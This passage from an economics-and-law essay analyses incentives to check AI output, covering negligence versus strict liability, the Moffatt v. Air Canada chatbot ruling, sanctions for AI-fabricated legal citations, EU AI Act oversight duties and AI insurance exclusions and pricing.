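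| Rule | Careful review | Skim |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $186 | $455 |
| Negligence, and the court can tell a skim from a careful review | $86 | $455 |
| Negligence, and the court accepts any recorded approval as careful | $86 | $5 |

Strict liability and negligence both lead to careful review if the court can see how well people checked the AI's work. If it can't, a firm gains under negligence by only skimming the work. A court could avoid this by presuming a firm careless unless it proves otherwise, but a careful firm with no proof would then pay as if liability were strict.

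Shavell explained in a 1986 paper that negligence has an advantage over strict liability when firms are poor, because a firm that takes enough care avoids liability entirely instead of just making it less likely. Under strict liability, the firm with $10,000 in assets saves $6 by skipping review. Under negligence, if the court can see what the firm did, it pays $86 for a review and nothing else, compared with $100 if it skips the review.

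However, a negligence rule can also lead a careful firm to delegate too much. If a severe error costs $1 million and courts treat a good review as sufficient care, a firm pays $86 when it reviews AI output and at least $361 when a person does the work. The firm will therefore delegate, although the full cost is $2,086 with AI and $1,361 with a person. To prevent this, courts would have to treat the decision to use AI as careless in itself.

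American courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to ordinary office work. Shavell (2018) says they reserve it for activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon, and he considers the requirement that the activity be uncommon a serious mistake. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites product liability as a precedent because courts relaxed the requirement to prove a manufacturer's negligence when customers had trouble doing so. *Acting with AI* (2026) would keep fault-based rules where a court can reconstruct what the person and the AI did, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where that evidence is missing.

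So better records could make negligence liability work. If a firm regularly plants errors and records how many its reviewers catch, a court can judge the quality of its reviews without knowing how anyone read a particular document. Bauer reaches a similar conclusion about contracts. A provider can promise to pay for its mistakes, but the promise is worth little if the client can't prove fault, the provider can't pay, or a court won't enforce the agreed sum. Bauer finds that in some of these cases the provider does better to invest in logs and audit trails.

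### A chatbot's false promise

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the site stated that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and the airline refused a refund.

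In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

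This was formally a negligence case, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. But the airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal didn't discuss how anyone had tested it, so the outcome was close to strict liability. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, make the same argument about a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI search summaries. They argue that if companies could blame the AI, they would have a reason to replace staff, whose mistakes they have to pay for, with AI.

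The ruling settles who pays but gives the airline little incentive to check its answers, because few people will pursue an airline for months over C$650. If only one misled customer in 50 did so, each false answer would cost the airline about C$16 on average.

### Why lawyers still cite cases that don't exist

In the best-known American case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted fake opinions, also written by ChatGPT. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

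Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of such cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 2,334 entries by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It covers court decisions that found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases, and where they ordered a payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.

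Looking up a case takes minutes, but lawyers may skip it because they think they are unlikely to be caught citing a fake. Suppose it takes an hour, worth $300, to look up every case in a filing, and there is a 1% chance that the filing contains a fake that the judge notices. Skipping the check then saves the lawyer money on average unless getting caught costs more than $30,000. It may well cost more than that, since a suspension or lost clients can cost far more than the fine. But a lawyer who trusts the AI may think the chance is 0.1%, and then getting caught would have to cost more than $300,000 to justify the check. As AI gets better, more lawyers will reason this way.

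Other people also bear much of the loss. A New York judge quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) warned that fake citations waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money. Some judges have made the person responsible cover this cost. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a lawyer must pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations.

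Incentives don't fully explain whether people check AI output. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who promised to stop citing nonexistent cases and then cited more "at the end of the very next sentence". People without a lawyer have no licence to lose, and they may not know how to look up a case, which makes checking harder for them.

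The problem is also rarer than the headlines suggest. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimated one documented incident for every 41,000 American court cases, not counting fakes that nobody caught. Robert reports that the database gained 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI and doesn't consider fake citations a major problem.

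The remaining errors may take longer to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes real cases cited for something they don't say. A lawyer who only confirms that a case exists will miss these errors, and reading every case takes much longer than looking it up. Sanctions for fabricated cases are therefore a poor guide to whether lawyers will read the cases they cite.

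### Legal duties to keep a person in the loop

A government can also require human oversight before any harm occurs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that Article 26(2) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people.

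These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

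Ben Green argued against relying on such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After reviewing 41 policies, he concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to justify using flawed systems. In the earlier figures, with $50,000 at stake, a person working alone costs $411 per output, including expected losses, while AI with a reviewer who skims costs $455. The public would therefore be worse off if a legal requirement for human approval led an agency to switch from the person to the AI.

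Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Blaming the nearest person does little to prevent the next failure. *How to Count AIs* argues that liability doesn't deter harm if the person held liable couldn't practically have prevented it.

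The lawyers in the citation cases don't fit Elish's description well, because they could have looked up the cases. A physician who has to approve hundreds of prescription renewals without seeing any blood tests fits it much better.

There is still a good case for keeping the duties. Without them, firms that bear only part of the loss would probably have no oversight at all, rather than better oversight. Even a weak reviewer can be worth paying for. If $50,000 is at stake and 1% of outputs contain severe errors, an $86 review pays for itself if it catches more than 17% of those errors. Article 14 also puts part of the burden on the maker, who can do more than the user to make errors visible. If a person has the power to reverse decisions, someone wrongly refused a loan can appeal to them.

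The disagreement is partly about evidence. Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting a system, that people can perform the oversight. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but sets no minimum detection rate, so a company might comply even if its reviewer catches very few errors. Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring that reviewers be tested with planted errors.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

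Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that, as of March, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would gain if firms bought separate policies for AI.

Some insurers have started to remove this cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective January 1, 2026. In late 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and people who manage others' money.

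Other insurers and agencies sell cover specifically for AI.

| Seller | Started | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | April 2025 | AI liability, with a limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Liability for AI agents, up to $50 million, tied to an audit |
| Coalition | December 2025 | Costs of responding to deepfakes |
| Testudo | January 2026 | AI liability for mid-sized firms |
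| HSB | March 2026 | AI liability for small businesses |

Leung and colleagues worked mainly from public materials such as press releases and product pages. They warn that a policy advertised as covering AI errors may not pay a particular claim.

### Why rare, correlated losses are hard to price

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure this year. The expected loss is $10,000 per firm. If the failures are independent, the insurer will almost never have to pay for more than 20 of them, so it needs $20 million in reserve. If all the firms use one AI model and fail together, it needs $1 billion. Premiums fund part of the reserve, and the investors who put up the rest expect a return. If that return is 8% a year, the premium would be about $10,700 per firm in the first case and $83,000 in the second. Few firms would pay $83,000 to insure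 against an expected loss of $10,000.

Real portfolios lie between these extremes, but Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. They recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the model provider until they can measure this risk. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such a failure across many policyholders at once. A firm can therefore be insured against its own agent's mistakes but not against a provider failure that affects many firms at the same time.

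Insurers also lack useful data. Severe failures take a long time to show up in claims, and Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can do alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, claims from two years ago involve agents whose longest tasks were 1/64 as long as today's. Losses can also be heavy-tailed, so an insurer can learn little about the right price from several years of low claims.

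### How insurers can require checking

Insurance can encourage or discourage checking. Shavell's 1986 paper shows that the effect depends on whether the insurer can observe the care its customers take. In the running example, full cover for a $50,000 error costs the insurer $500 per output without review and $100 with it. An insurer that can confirm that outputs were reviewed can offer a discount of up to $400 for each review, which costs the firm $86. If the insurer can't confirm this, the firm pays the same premium either way and has no financial reason to review. Silent cover removes the incentive in this way, since the insurer may not know that the firm uses AI.

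Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI systems before covering them, repeat the tests regularly, and base premiums on the results and the safeguards in place. Insurers set a precedent in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. Its mark became a test of whether a product was insurable, and parts of its standards later became law.

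A reviewer is harder to check than a fuse, because the reviewer may work carefully during an audit and skim the rest of the year. An insurer would learn more from planting errors in the firm's ordinary work than from an audit, and it could base the premium on the share that reviewers catch. It could also require backups and spending limits, which are easy to verify and reduce the loss from a failure (L) even when reviewers skim.

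### How the choice moves

In this example, a severe error on the task costs $200,000, and the error rates and other costs are the same as before. The table shows the firm's expected cost per output under four arrangements, excluding any premium that doesn't depend on how the firm does the work.

| Who pays for a severe error | Unchecked AI | AI with review | Person alone | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
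| The firm pays everything, or pays a premium that matches its expected losses | $2,000 | $486 | $561 | AI with review |
| The customer pays everything above $5,000, by contract | $50 | $96 | $366 | Unchecked AI |
| The insurer pays everything above $10,000, for a flat premium | $100 | $106 | $371 | Unchecked AI |
| As above, but the policy excludes AI errors | $2,000 | $486 | $371 | Person alone |

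The first row includes the full loss, so AI with review is the cheapest way to do this task when everyone's costs are counted. Under the flat premium, the insurer could get the firm to review the AI's work again by raising the deductible from $10,000 to $25,000.

The exclusion in the last row discourages AI use too much, because the policy still covers a person's mistakes. Giving the task back to a person saves the firm $115 per output but raises the total cost by $75. The exclusion also changes the firm's choice only if the firm has enough assets to lose. With assets of $10,000, the firm would keep using AI unchecked, at a cost to itself of $100 per output.
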